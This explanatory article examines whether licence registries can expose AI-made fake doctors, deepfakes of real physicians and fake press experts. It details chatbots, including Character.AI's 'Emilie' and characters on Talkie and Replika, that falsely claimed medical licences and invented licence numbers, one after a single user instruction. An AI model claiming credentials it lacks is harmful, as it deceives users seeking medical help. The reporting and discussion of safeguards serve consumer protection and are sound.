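# Can professional licence registries protect people from AI impersonation of experts?

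## What is a professional registry, and what would it have to prove about someone speaking online?

A professional registry is the official record of who holds a licence to practise a profession, such as medicine, law or pharmacy, and whether that licence is current. Licensing boards and other regulators keep these records, and the public can search many of them. People usually look someone up because of an appointment or a job application. AI has added another reason, because software can now produce a convincing video of a doctor who does not exist, or of a real doctor saying things she never said. A viewer unsure whether to believe the speaker might reasonably check the registry. This would be of limited help, because an entry shows that a named person holds a licence, not that the speaker is that person.

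### Licences and the records of them

A licence is legal permission, from a state or professional body, to practise a profession or use its title. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) distinguishes licensing from two lighter kinds of regulation in the United States. Licensing restricts both the work and the title. Certification lets anyone do the work, but only people who meet the standard may use the word "certified". Registration requires people to give the state a name, an address and a description of services before starting work, but they need not prove any training. Job titles do not always match these categories. A "certified nurse aide" in an American nursing home is effectively licensed, because nobody may do the job there without the certificate. A registry, unlike registration, is only a list, and states keep lists of licensed doctors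 too.

State medical boards license American doctors. Each state has a law, usually called the Medical Practice Act, that sets the requirements for practising medicine there and gives a board the power to enforce them, according to the *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the boards' national association. An applicant needs a medical degree, at least a year of postgraduate training and a pass in a national examination, according to FSMB's *About Physician Licensure*. Board staff confirm the degree and training, query a national database of disciplinary actions, and check the applicant's answers for gaps and inconsistencies. Doctors must then renew the licence, usually every year or two.

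A doctor's registry entry is a public online profile published by a medical board. It gives at least the status of the licence and any disciplinary history, according to FSMB's *Information For Consumers*. Some boards add the medical school, later training, specialty certification, malpractice payments or criminal convictions.

Many people who give advice for a living are not listed in any licence registry. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, 71.3% of workers in healthcare practitioner and technical jobs and 59.8% in legal jobs had a licence, but only 17.3% in business and financial operations did. These groups are broad and include technicians and assistants as well as doctors and lawyers. Still, a missing entry is strong evidence against someone who claims to be a practising physician, but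 very little evidence against someone who claims to be a budgeting coach.

Several other credentials can be mistaken for a licence on a profile page. A degree shows that a university taught and examined someone. In the United States, an MD alone does not permit anyone to practise, and most jurisdictions forbid MD holders to present themselves to the public as physicians without a local licence. A membership shows that an association admitted someone under its own rules. An employer's badge shows that someone has a job, which is decent indirect evidence of a licence if the employer is a hospital that checks licences, but no evidence if it is a company that sells supplements. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *What is Accreditation?* defines accreditation as an independent group's check that a programme meets industry standards, so it applies to nursing schools rather than individual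 nurses.

Careful employers do not rely on certificates supplied by the applicant, since anyone can forge one or keep showing one that has expired. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and other care providers, requires primary-source verification, in which the employer confirms a credential with the body that issued it. The Joint Commission's *Primary Source Verification* defines that source, for a licence, as the state licensing board or another agency officially mandated to provide verification. Its *What is Primary Source Verification and to whom does it apply?* makes the employer, not the licensed person, responsible for the check, and does not accept a copy of the licence as verification. The employer must also record who made the check, when, what they checked and what they found.

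A member of the public can do a simple version of the same check by searching a board's website, though a screenshot of the registry page posted by the speaker does not count. The hospital still has an advantage over the online viewer, because the applicant eventually turns up in person.

### The registry as a trust anchor

In internet security terms, the registry is a trust anchor, a source that others accept as the starting point for checking a claim. One definition in the *trust anchor* glossary entry from the US government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is "an authoritative entity for which trust is assumed". Trust in the anchor has to be assumed because every chain of checking must stop somewhere.

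When someone opens a bank's website, for example, the site sends the browser a certificate, a small file that ties the site's address to a public key and carries the digital signature of an organisation known as a certificate authority. The browser has no prior record of the bank, but it stores a list of authorities that its maker has decided to accept. It follows the signatures from the bank's certificate back to one of those authorities, as Mozilla's *Secure website certificate* explains for Firefox. The bank's server must then use the private key that matches the certificate, or the connection fails. An impostor can copy the certificate, which is public, but can't complete the connection without the secret key.

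If the same arrangement existed for professions, the anchor would be the registry, or a key it used to sign its records. Someone would have to choose which registries to accept. Firefox comes with a set of anchors, and Mozilla describes maintaining it as constant work that involves evaluating new anchors, monitoring old ones and reacting to incidents. American medicine alone has more than 50 boards that license MDs and another 14 for osteopathic doctors, so a list that also covered therapists, lawyers, pharmacists and financial advisers in many countries would be long.

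That is a matter of effort, but the private key is a harder problem because an ordinary registry entry has nothing like it. The entry connects a licence to a name, which anyone can type.

### Four checks on one video

Suppose a video circulates online in which "Dr A, cardiologist", wearing a white coat, recommends a supplement for high blood pressure. Before taking this as a cardiologist's advice, a viewer would need answers to four separate questions.

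| Check | What it asks about the video | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Licence check | Does Dr A have a licence, and is it current? | The state medical board, through its registry |
| Holder check | Is the person behind the account the Dr A to whom the board issued that licence? | A platform or identity service that has compared a live person with identity documents and with the registry |
| Message check | Did Dr A make or approve this video? | Dr A, or a system that lets her sign what she publishes |
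| Scope check | Does the advice fall within the field and the place that the licence covers? | The board for the place, a specialty body for part of the field, and somebody's judgement for the rest |

A viewer can check a doctor's licence in a few minutes. If no board lists a Dr A, she is probably invented. If a board does list her, the viewer knows that a doctor of that name exists and is licensed to practise, but not whether she is the person in the video, because whoever made it may have taken her name from the same registry.

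The holder check requires identity proofing, which means establishing that a person is who they say they are, usually with an identity document and a live face check. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's standard on the subject, divides the process into three steps. Resolution narrows the claim to one real individual. Validation confirms that the documents and personal details are genuine. Verification confirms that the documents were issued to the person presenting them.

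Verification is close to what the holder check needs, with a licence in place of a passport, but a registry entry is poor identity evidence. For identity evidence to count as "strong", Temoshok and colleagues require it to include a facial image or some other biometric, and the items that FSMB lists for doctors' online profiles do not include a photograph. So a platform would have to match the live face to a passport or driving licence, and then match the details on that document to the registry. The second match can go wrong when two doctors share a name, or when a doctor has changed her name since she qualified. Photographs in the registry would help the platform, but they would do little for the viewer at home, since a forger could copy the photograph and give the speaker in the video the same face.

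A platform would normally do identity proofing once, when it opens the account or first grants it special status. After that it relies on authentication, which checks at each login only whether the person controls the password, phone or security key that belongs to the account. According to the authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a successful login gives reasonable assurance that today's user is the same one as before. Authentication does not stop a doctor from handing her password to a marketing agency, and NIST concedes that very few technical controls can detect or prevent such willing sharing.

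An account can therefore carry a video that its owner never saw, even if she has passed every identity check, so the message check must be separate from the holder check. Many clips also circulate as copies on strangers' accounts, where Dr A's login can't show whether they are genuine. The viewer needs evidence of authenticity, which NIST's *Glossary* defines as the property that data came from its purported source. Dr A could provide that evidence by signing the file digitally with a private key. Anyone could then test the signature with the matching public key, provided that a body they trusted had vouched that the key was hers. Without such a signature, somebody has to ask her, because the board licenses people and keeps no record of what they post.

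The registry helps somewhat with the scope check, though less than one might expect. The easier half of that check is where the licence applies. A Texas licence permits practice in Texas, but the video can be watched anywhere. Even under the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, an agreement that speeds up licensing across member states, a doctor receives a separate licence from each state. State laws may also differ on whether talking to a camera counts as practising medicine in the viewer's state.

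Field is harder to check, because American medical licences cover medicine as a whole and not a specialty. The word "cardiologist" in the caption is a second claim with a different primary source. It refers to specialty training and usually to certification by a non-governmental body, such as a member board of the American Board of Medical Specialties. Most American doctors have such a certification, but it is not legally required, and only some state boards show it on their profiles. A viewer could confirm both and still not know whether this supplement is a matter for cardiologists, nutrition researchers or nobody, because no lookup would show that.

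Suppose the video passes every check. The licence is current, the account belongs to the real Dr A, she recorded the video herself, and she is talking about her own field to viewers in her own state. The supplement may still do nothing for blood pressure. A licence shows that she met a standard of education and conduct when the board last assessed her, but competent doctors can be mistaken, out of date or paid by a manufacturer.

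Website certificates have the same limit. *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* (Aas, 2015), written for the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, explains that a basic certificate shows only that a key belongs to a domain, not whether the site is reputable or safe. It also notes that a site's content can change much faster than certificates are issued or revoked. The mismatch is worse for a licence renewed every year or two, because its holder can post several videos a day.

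People still read more into such marks than they prove. Google said in a statement that appears in TechRadar's *Chrome is ditching its browser security warning* that only 11% of participants in its 2021 research correctly understood the lock icon that browsers show beside a secure address, and that nearly all phishing sites display it. People would probably misread a "licensed doctor" label in the same way, and perhaps more seriously, since they have better reason to link a medical licence with sound advice than a lock icon with an honest site.

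The licence does make Dr A answerable for her conduct. A board can suspend or revoke it, and FSMB says that boards hold doctors to account when they step outside their expertise and harm a patient with substandard care. That happens after the harm, and generally after a complaint. A board first decides whether it has the authority to investigate a complaint, and a recommendation to strangers on a video app may not count as patient care.

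## How are experts impersonated with AI, and which fakes would a registry lookup expose?

A registry lookup can expose an invented expert if the name is unusual and the claimed profession requires a licence. It cannot expose a deepfake, an AI-made or AI-altered recording in which a real person appears to say something they never said, because the real person's licence is valid. People who sell health products online use both invented experts and deepfakes. Other fake experts never appear on camera but are quoted in newspapers.

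Among the 100 most-viewed YouTube videos about elderly health in April 2026, more featured fake experts than real ones. Kim (2026), in the Korean article *Grandma, do you watch health YouTube?*, cites figures from the Korea Health Promotion Institute, a public agency, showing that 42 of the videos used AI and 24 of those featured someone posing as a doctor or other expert. Only six of the 100 videos featured a real expert.

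### Experts who do not exist

An invented persona is an expert whose name, face and qualifications are made up. In December 2026 seven newsrooms linked more than 70 of them to a network of companies around Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian business that sells diet and health apps. Silverman (2026) traces one of the network's advertisements in *The doctors weren't real. The €400 million business was*. The advertisement's headline was "Cardiologist Warns: Stop These 3 Habits", but the text cited a gynaecologist, Dr Miranda Harris. It linked to an article bylined Alexandra Pierce, MD, which quoted an endocrinologist named Andrew Hart and a neurologist named Julia Mitchell. All of these invented experts endorsed the same diet app.

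The network advertised through more than 90 Facebook pages featuring fake doctors, scientists and influencers. The newsrooms analysed over 30,000 of the advertisements. According to Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse*, Meta, which owns Facebook, showed these 443 million times in the European Union, and eight in ten led to websites styled as health news. The number of viewers is smaller, since one user may see the same advertisement many times. The full campaign was larger than the sample, as seven of the pages alone ran more than 135,000 advertisements. Meta publishes no comparable figures for the United States, which former employees described as Kilo's main market.

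The newsrooms drew on company records, interviews with former employees and open-source research, but the photographs alone were strong evidence that "Dr. Elizabeth Hartman, MD, Endocrinologist" was fake. More than 3,000 advertisements in the sample quoted her, using at least 40 different pictures that did not all show the same person. Many of the pictures were AI-generated or came from stock libraries.

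As the stock pictures show, a seller can invent a doctor without AI. But with AI, the seller can easily generate new faces and choose one that buyers are likely to trust. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which older-looking AI doctor avatars received higher trust ratings.

An ordinary viewer could not have caught Dr Hartman the way the journalists did, because the trick is visible only when many advertisements are compared. But a viewer needs only her name to look her up in a registry. If no medical board lists an Elizabeth Hartman, the licence check has failed and the viewer can stop there, because the holder, message and scope checks all require a licensed person.

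A registry lookup is less reliable when the name is common. There may well be a licensed Dr Julia Mitchell somewhere in the United States, and a viewer who finds her entry will think the advertisement is genuine. Unless the advertisement also gives a state or a licence number, the viewer cannot tell whether the entry is for the doctor it claims to show or for someone else with the same name. When an advertisement crosses borders, the viewer must first guess which country's registry to search.

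The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es found a similar trade in ordinary Facebook accounts. Its *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) covers 232 profiles and pages, in English and Spanish, which together had more than 81.5 million followers and directed them to supplements, guides and books. Only 37 of the accounts presented themselves as doctors, and the others included supposed grandparents and healers. A licence check could neither confirm nor expose the accounts that most of this audience followed, because no registry covers roles such as grandparent.

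One supposed doctor's account used the name "Dra Barbara" but had "Dr K. Smith" in its profile picture. Another, "Dr Alejandro Gómez", posted a video claiming that four fruits starve cancer cells, and invited viewers to comment "NATURAL" to receive an ebook. One viewer replied, "Thank you for your advice, doctor." Maldita.es ran the video through Google's Gemini, which detected SynthID, a digital watermark that Google's AI tools add to what they generate. The fact-checkers also found no evidence that Gómez existed.

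These two findings support each other, but the watermark shows only that Google's tools made the video. It doesn't rule out a real Dr Alejandro Gómez, who could be presenting genuine advice through an AI avatar. A registry would be of little help here, because the name is so common in Spanish that the registers of several countries probably list at least one doctor with it.

A name search can also fail when a real doctor posts under a pseudonym. A network called Vitality Sphere gained millions of followers with AI-generated health videos. Its accounts credited the videos and a series of books to "Dr. Kim Bado", a "Surgeon & Health expert". Indicator's *A real doctor used a pseudonym to post viral health AI slop* revealed that Bado was a real doctor's pen name. A search for Bado would presumably find nothing, and the viewer would wrongly conclude that no doctor was involved. This mistake does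 little harm to the viewer, who is right to distrust the account, but it matters more to a medical board, which can discipline a doctor only if it can identify them.

### Real doctors who never said it

Athni's *Classifying Physician Deepfakes*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in September 2026, classifies these frauds and lists "AI physicians" and "AI impersonation" as separate keywords. The distinction matters for registries because a lookup would find no licence for an AI physician, but for an impersonated one it would find the real doctor's valid licence.

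David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, learned he had been deepfaked when a colleague emailed in August 2025 to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok, where he had no account. Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) describes how someone altered footage of him at a Public Health England conference so that he appeared to discuss "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom of menopause, and then recommend a probiotic from Wellness Nest, an American supplements company.

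The same TikTok account, @better_healthy_life, carried eight videos of Duncan Selbie, the former chief executive of Public Health England, who had spoken at the same conference. It also carried a crude fake of the Russian economist Natalia Zubarevich discussing the menopause in both a British and an American accent. Full Fact found apparent deepfakes promoting Wellness Nest on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube too, but did not establish who made them. Wellness Nest pays people to share links that bring in sales, but it told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it. Someone had published a guide to earning money from Wellness Nest with deepfakes, including advice on whom to impersonate and how to get past the platforms' detection.

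Getting the videos removed took more than six weeks. The university reported them, and TikTok replied that the videos broke no rules. Taylor-Robinson and his children then reported them, and TikTok restricted their visibility but left them up. TikTok banned the account only after Full Fact wrote to it on 24 September, and later blamed a moderating error. By then the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views.

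Divya Perumal, an eye surgeon in Auckland, had a similar experience in May 2026. mivision's *Deepfake Scam Hits NZ Ophthalmologist* (2026) describes a Facebook video advertisement, made to look like a news item, in which Perumal and the journalist Mike McRoberts appeared to endorse an eye treatment she had supposedly created. Both seemed to be reading, in her words, "a script which we hadn't written". *Auckland ophthalmologist victim of deepfake video* (Jones, 2026) adds that the advertisement called the product a "miracle cure" for glaucoma, cataracts and dementia, and had her denounce the medical industry as "a cartel". A patient who believed it might stop using prescribed glaucoma drops and permanently lose sight.

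A member of the public told Perumal about the advertisement. She tried to report it to Meta, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026), a blog post that also cites her own article in *New Zealand Doctor*. Meta asked for the post's web address on its form, but the advertisement was a paid promotion without an ordinary post address, so her attempt to report it failed.

A cautious patient who looked Perumal up would have found nothing wrong. Healthpoint's *Dr Divya Perumal*, an entry in a New Zealand directory of health services, shows full registration since 30 November 2009 and a "vocational scope" of ophthalmology. Unlike an American medical licence, this record names a specialty, which makes the fraud more convincing. It confirms that the woman in the advertisement is a real, currently licensed eye specialist, but not that she made the advertisement. Websites that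 copy a real pharmacy's name and registration details exploit the same weakness.

The fake Perumal passes the licence check and, at least for glaucoma and cataracts, the scope check. It fails the holder check because a stranger placed the advertisement, and the message check because Perumal never approved it. The scope check might have helped with Taylor-Robinson, since a children's public health doctor is an odd choice to explain the menopause, but it helps only when the forger picks an expert whose field doesn't match the topic.

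Registries help little when the person impersonated does work that needs no licence. Besides the economist, Full Fact found apparent deepfakes of a marketing professor. The late Michael Mosley, a British celebrity doctor, was another frequent target. But a search for Mosley might expose the fake, since an up-to-date register should not show a dead man as licensed to practise.

The Korean figures include 30 videos with an apparent expert, of which 24 were fake and six real. Suppose the real experts all held licences. If the 24 fakes were all invented people with unusual names, a lookup would expose every fake and confirm the six real experts. If the fakes were all deepfakes of licensed doctors, all 30 videos would pass the lookup, and a viewer who relied on it would be wrong about 80% of them.

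The real mix is probably somewhere in between, but sellers can change it. If viewers or platforms routinely looked up names, sellers could replace invented doctors with the stolen identities of real ones. This would not be a big step, since Silverman reports that companies in the Kilo network already used real physicians' names and likenesses without permission.

Full Fact checked TikTok videos of several American academics by asking the academics themselves, who confirmed that the videos were fake. Asking works, but it is slow and leaves doctors to answer for videos they may not know exist. Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026) reports that the American Medical Association asked lawmakers in April 2026 to close legal gaps and modernise identity protections. According to SmarterArticles, the association's proposals include the principle that individual doctors should not be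 responsible for watching for fakes.

### Can viewers tell by looking?

Registries cannot recognise deepfakes, and most people do little better than guess. SmarterArticles cites a 2024 meta-analysis that pooled results from 56 papers and 86,155 participants. People correctly told real from fake audio, images, text and video 55.54% of the time, while guessing would score about 50%. In a 2025 test of 2,000 British and American consumers by the biometrics firm iProov, only 0.1% classified every item correctly. Participants were about 60% confident in their answers, whether they were right or wrong. The firm has a commercial interest in such results, but they agree with the academic ones.

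AI-generated voices are also hard to detect. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which participants mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

None of these figures comes from a test with fake doctors. The closest evidence is from *Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Strabismus Surgery Video-Based Education*, a study in which patients having surgery for misaligned eyes watched educational videos presented by AI avatars of ophthalmologists. The patients generally had difficulty telling that the videos were AI-generated, although a few noticed something unnatural about one of the avatars. Because the videos were part of their care, they had less reason to be suspicious than someone scrolling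 through Facebook, though many Facebook users aren't looking for fakes either.

Even people who know a doctor can be fooled by a deepfake of them. Taylor-Robinson told Full Fact that a friend's wife was almost taken in by a deepfake of him until her daughter pointed out that it was obviously fake. An American patient, Beth Holland, paid $300 for a useless cream after seeing a deepfake of her own doctor recommend it, according to SmarterArticles. Helyer Donaldson's *Fears deepfake adverts for medicines putting people at risk* quotes the president of a diabetes society in New Zealand, who knew of at least three doctors whose names and images scammers had used. Several patients had probably bought the advertised supplements.

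In the three online experiments of *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), distorted pictures and deepfake artefacts, such as glitches in a face or voice, made viewers find the message less credible. This reaction should help protect people from crude fakes like the economist with two accents, but it will help less as fakes improve and have fewer flaws to notice.

Even a viewer who knows that a video is fake may be unable to disregard it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes an experiment that used two deepfakes and two genuine videos with the same scripts and backgrounds, and measured how far the content swayed participants' judgements. The deepfakes still influenced people who had received a warning. If the same is true of videos of invented doctors, checking the registry before a platform shows the video will do more good than checking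 it after a viewer has watched.

### Experts in the newspaper

Fake experts also reach the public through journalists. In April 2025 the British trade publication Press Gazette reported that national newspapers had widely quoted experts who appeared not to exist. *PR industry alarmed at rise of fake commenters exposed by Press Gazette* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that the BBC then removed an article from its archive, that News UK, Reach and Yahoo News also removed stories, and that one national publisher called all its freelance contributors to warn them.

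By January 2026 Press Gazette had identified more than 50 experts it could not verify, and British news outlets had cited them over 1,000 times, according to Communicate magazine's *Fake experts expose trust risks for journalists and PRs* (2026). Much of this seems to be search marketing, in which agencies send out expert commentary to raise a client's website in search results. The quotations don't need to sell anything, so they can be sensible, which makes them harder to spot as fake than a doctor's claim that fruit starves cancer.

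Press Gazette rightly treats "could not verify" as a weaker finding than "does not exist". One commentator its reporters contacted turned out not to exist, while another declined to share credentials or other proof. Press Gazette's *Named 50 experts and linked brands publishers should treat with caution* asks journalists to report further cases and invites anyone listed unfairly to get in touch. Unlike a registry, the list contains names to avoid. A seller whose expert appears on it can invent another the same afternoon, whereas a medical register doesn't need updating to exclude an invented doctor.

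A register helps only if the expert claims a licensed profession, and much newspaper advice on money, relationships or the home comes from people who need no licence. Journalists should check the register where there is one, but anyone can send an email in a real psychiatrist's name. Even if the entry is valid, they still need to confirm that the sender is the person listed.

Journalists can do that check fairly easily. An editor can call the expert through the switchboard of a hospital or firm, rather than the number in the press release, and read the quotation back. The call covers both the holder check and the message check. It requires no new technology, but it takes time, which is scarce when some journalists report receiving dozens or hundreds of dubious press releases. Publishers have begun to review how they use journalist-request platforms, where reporters ask for comment and publicists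 offer experts. Press Gazette's *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* notes that the industry behind fake experts is still churning out AI-generated commentary.

The table shows how each kind of fake fares when someone looks up the name and does nothing else.

| Kind of fake | Check that fails | Does a registry lookup alone expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented doctor with an unusual name | Licence check | Yes, if the viewer searches the right registry |
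| Invented doctor who shares a name with a real one | Holder check | No, unless the location, specialty or licence number gives it away |
| Real doctor posting under an invented name | Licence check, for the invented name | Partly: the name fails, but the doctor stays hidden |
| Deepfake of a licensed doctor | Holder check and message check | No, and the valid entry makes the fake more convincing |
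| Deepfake of an academic whose work needs no licence | Holder check and message check | No, because there is no entry to look up |
| Invented expert in the press who claims a licensed profession | Licence check | Usually, unless the name matches a real licence holder |
| Invented expert in the press who claims an unlicensed occupation | Holder check, because there is no such person | No |

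## What happens when a chatbot claims a licence it does not have?

A chatbot's claim to hold a medical licence is always false, because medical boards license people, not software. If the chatbot gives a licence number, a search of the registry will usually confirm that the claim is false. Even so, several popular chatbots gave false numbers to people who asked for them in 2026. Pennsylvania sued one company over this, and several states have passed laws against such claims. The companies could probably prevent many of these claims by changing their products.

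### The case against Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a website and app where users design AI characters and chat with them. Users had made more than 18 million characters, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). The department filed this complaint on 1 May 2026 on behalf of the State Board of Medicine, so it gives only the state's side.

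An investigator for the department opened a free account in Harrisburg, the state capital, and searched the site for "psychiatry". He chose "Emilie" from the many characters listed. Its description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess if medication might help him, and it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

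The chatbot also said it had studied medicine at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was fully registered as a psychiatrist in Britain. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave the number PS306189. According to the department, this is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number.

The licence number made the claim easier to check, since "Emilie" has no surname to search for. A user who looked up the number would have found that the claim was false. But a precise-looking number may also persuade a user not to check.

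By 17 April 2026 users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. Some of those users presumably knew that they were role-playing.

The investigation came from a task force of 12 department employees that began work in February. The department also set up a complaint form and hotline for reporting chatbots that practise without a licence, and they had brought in 18 complaints by May, according to *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (White, 2026).

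Pennsylvania sued under its existing Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone without a current licence to practise medicine or attempt to offer to do so. At the board's request, a court can order an offender to stop, and the board doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. The state alleges no injury and does not argue that Emilie's medical statements were wrong. In *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, the state announced that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would apply while the case continued. No other state's medical board seems to have used such an act to sue over a chatbot before, according to *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* (2026), an essay from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre.

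Character Technologies would not discuss the lawsuit, but said in a statement that its characters are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying" (Michigan Public, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor*, 2026). Every chat carries a disclaimer saying so, and the company also tells users not to rely on characters for professional advice. One of the company's arguments, according to the law firm Dechert (2026), is that users cannot reasonably claim to have relied on a conversation once a site has told them it is fiction.

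That argument would be stronger against a patient suing for compensation than against a board that doesn't have to prove harm. The company might do better to argue that a character in labelled fiction, like an actor in a hospital drama, isn't claiming to be a doctor. But an actor doesn't offer to assess a viewer for medication, and Emilie claimed a Pennsylvania licence in reply to a direct question from someone in Pennsylvania.

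The company may also argue that it isn't responsible for what its users create. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online platforms from liability for content that users post, and a commentator quoted by TechTarget expected the company to rely on it. A user created Emilie, but the company's own model generated the licence number. *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026), from the law firm Alston & Bird, treats it as an open question how far a company must ensure that user-made characters don't claim licences.

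No court appears to have ruled on these arguments by early December 2026, and by then Character Technologies was selling the chatbot. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the website, apps and AI models, at a little over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The chatbots will stay online under the new owner if the bankruptcy court approves the sale. The hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

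About 40 attorneys general have tried to use the sale to get what Pennsylvania sought in its lawsuit. In October they told the court they wanted any buyer to remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys, among other conditions (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). In November, Rijo reported that the draft sale contract included none of the states' nine conditions (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). Unless the court adds them, Pennsylvania could win an order against a company that no longer runs the chatbot.

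### Five more false licence numbers

Other companies' chatbots make the same claim. Spotlight PA, a nonprofit newsroom, tested ten of them about a month after the lawsuit, and five (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*).

A reporter found ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots through online articles and message boards. On each one, the reporter chose a ready-made doctor character or, where necessary, typed a description to create one, then listed hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Some of the chatbots first replied that they needed more information.

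Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" was a ready-made character that anyone browsing the site could talk to. It had more than 37,000 "connectors", the site's word for people who have used a character. It suggested that the symptoms described to it could come from depression, claimed five years of practice, and gave its licence number as "12345".

Replika and Nomi have no ready-made characters, so the reporter had to create at least two of the five doctors. The Replika character first said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It produced a licence number only after the reporter told the character that it was a doctor. A user who had typed that instruction would be unlikely to believe the number, so this is weaker evidence of deception than the Dr. Jenna case. The test shows that false licence numbers are easy to get, but it didn't measure how often users come across them without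 trying.

Kindroid told Spotlight PA that when a user asks a character playing a physician for a licence number, the model generates something that fits the role, just as it would make up a patient's history. The company said the model "does not, and cannot, query the Pennsylvania medical board's actual registry". An invented number could therefore belong to a real doctor by chance, so a user who looks one up should also check that the name matches.

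### Can a company block the claim?

The simplest remedy is for the company to stop its model from claiming a licence or producing a licence number. This doesn't require access to a registry, because the company already knows that its chatbot has no licence. The company could reject descriptions such as "licensed psychiatrist" when users create characters. It could also train the model to say that it is software whenever it is asked about its credentials, even during role-play. As a last safeguard, a second program could scan each reply and block any that contains a licence claim.

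The scan would need to be designed carefully, because a simple filter on the words "licence number" would also block a chatbot that was explaining how to look up a real doctor. Users would also lose some harmless fiction, such as a hospital drama in which a character shows her credentials, but that is a minor loss.

The evidence that blocking works is encouraging but limited. White reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed medical professionals under the same circumstances. This shows that a chatbot can avoid the claim, but not why these ones did. The reason could be a specific block, broader training or the lack of a ready-made doctor character. The Replika character was cautious at first, but dropped its caution after a single instruction. Replika told Spotlight PA that it had "taken measures" in response to the concerns in Pennsylvania's lawsuit, but didn't describe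 them. A proper test would ask a chatbot the same questions many times before and after the company added a block, and include users who tried to talk it out of refusing.

Many companies rely on disclaimers instead. Some sites put them in the terms of service, making users responsible for verifying what the chatbot tells them. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told Spotlight PA that she wasn't convinced such warnings get through. The experiment in which deepfakes swayed people despite warnings gives her doubt some support, although it used videos rather than conversations. A disclaimer also leaves the user to decide which of two statements on the same screen to believe, the one calling the doctor fictional or the one giving a licence number.

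A block works only if the company running the chatbot chooses to include it. A supplement seller who runs a freely downloadable model can leave it out, and the people who invented Dr Hartman for a diet app would have no reason to add one.

### Claiming to be a doctor and acting as one

Under Pennsylvania's act and similar laws elsewhere, a regulator can take action against someone for practising medicine without a licence or for falsely claiming to have one. The Petrie-Flom Center essay explains why the second ground is better suited to cases involving chatbots.

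To show that a chatbot practised medicine, a regulator has to say when a conversation becomes treatment. This is especially hard in mental health, where much of the treatment is talking. A chatbot can move from sympathy to assessment to something like therapy with no clear boundary between them. With a human therapist, a court could look for an appointment, a fee or a consulting room, but a chatbot is available at any hour, usually for a flat subscription, in the same chat window people use for other tasks such as homework.

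A false claim to hold a licence is much easier to prove. The regulator needs a transcript of the claim and a registry search that finds no matching licence. It can also act before a patient is harmed, because the claim itself breaks the law.

The essay nevertheless predicts that cases like Emilie's will be a small share of future cases. Many companies already disclaim any medical role. The terms of Wysa, a mental health app, state that it doesn't provide medical advice or diagnoses. The essay describes openly claiming a licence as a design mistake that companies have good reason to fix, especially now that a medical board has sued over one such claim. Most chatbots would then claim no credentials but still do much of what a therapist does.

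This seems right in the long run, though five companies had not fixed the mistake a month after Pennsylvania sued. One lawsuit already looks like the harder kind, in which the chatbot doesn't claim a licence and a registry can't help because the user has nothing to look up. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports that a man alleges ChatGPT violated California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health.

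### Laws written for chatbots

Some states have passed laws specifically against false claims by AI. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI systems from using terms that falsely imply a healthcare licence. Oregon's HB 2748 is narrower and covers nursing titles, while Tennessee has restricted mental health titles. *American Medical Association Shares Framework to Address the Escalating Risk* (Narang, 2026) places Nebraska's Conversational AI Safety Act in the same group. Under such laws, regulators don't have to argue over whether a statute written for human impostors also applies to software.

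Other laws restrict the services a chatbot can provide. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These bans could apply to a chatbot that never mentions a licence, but regulators must still decide which conversations count as therapy.

A New York bill, S7263A, would stop companies from escaping liability by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, a defence much like Character Technologies'. Companies would face penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The state Senate passed the bill on 26 May 2026, and it was awaiting action in the Assembly when Dechert described it.

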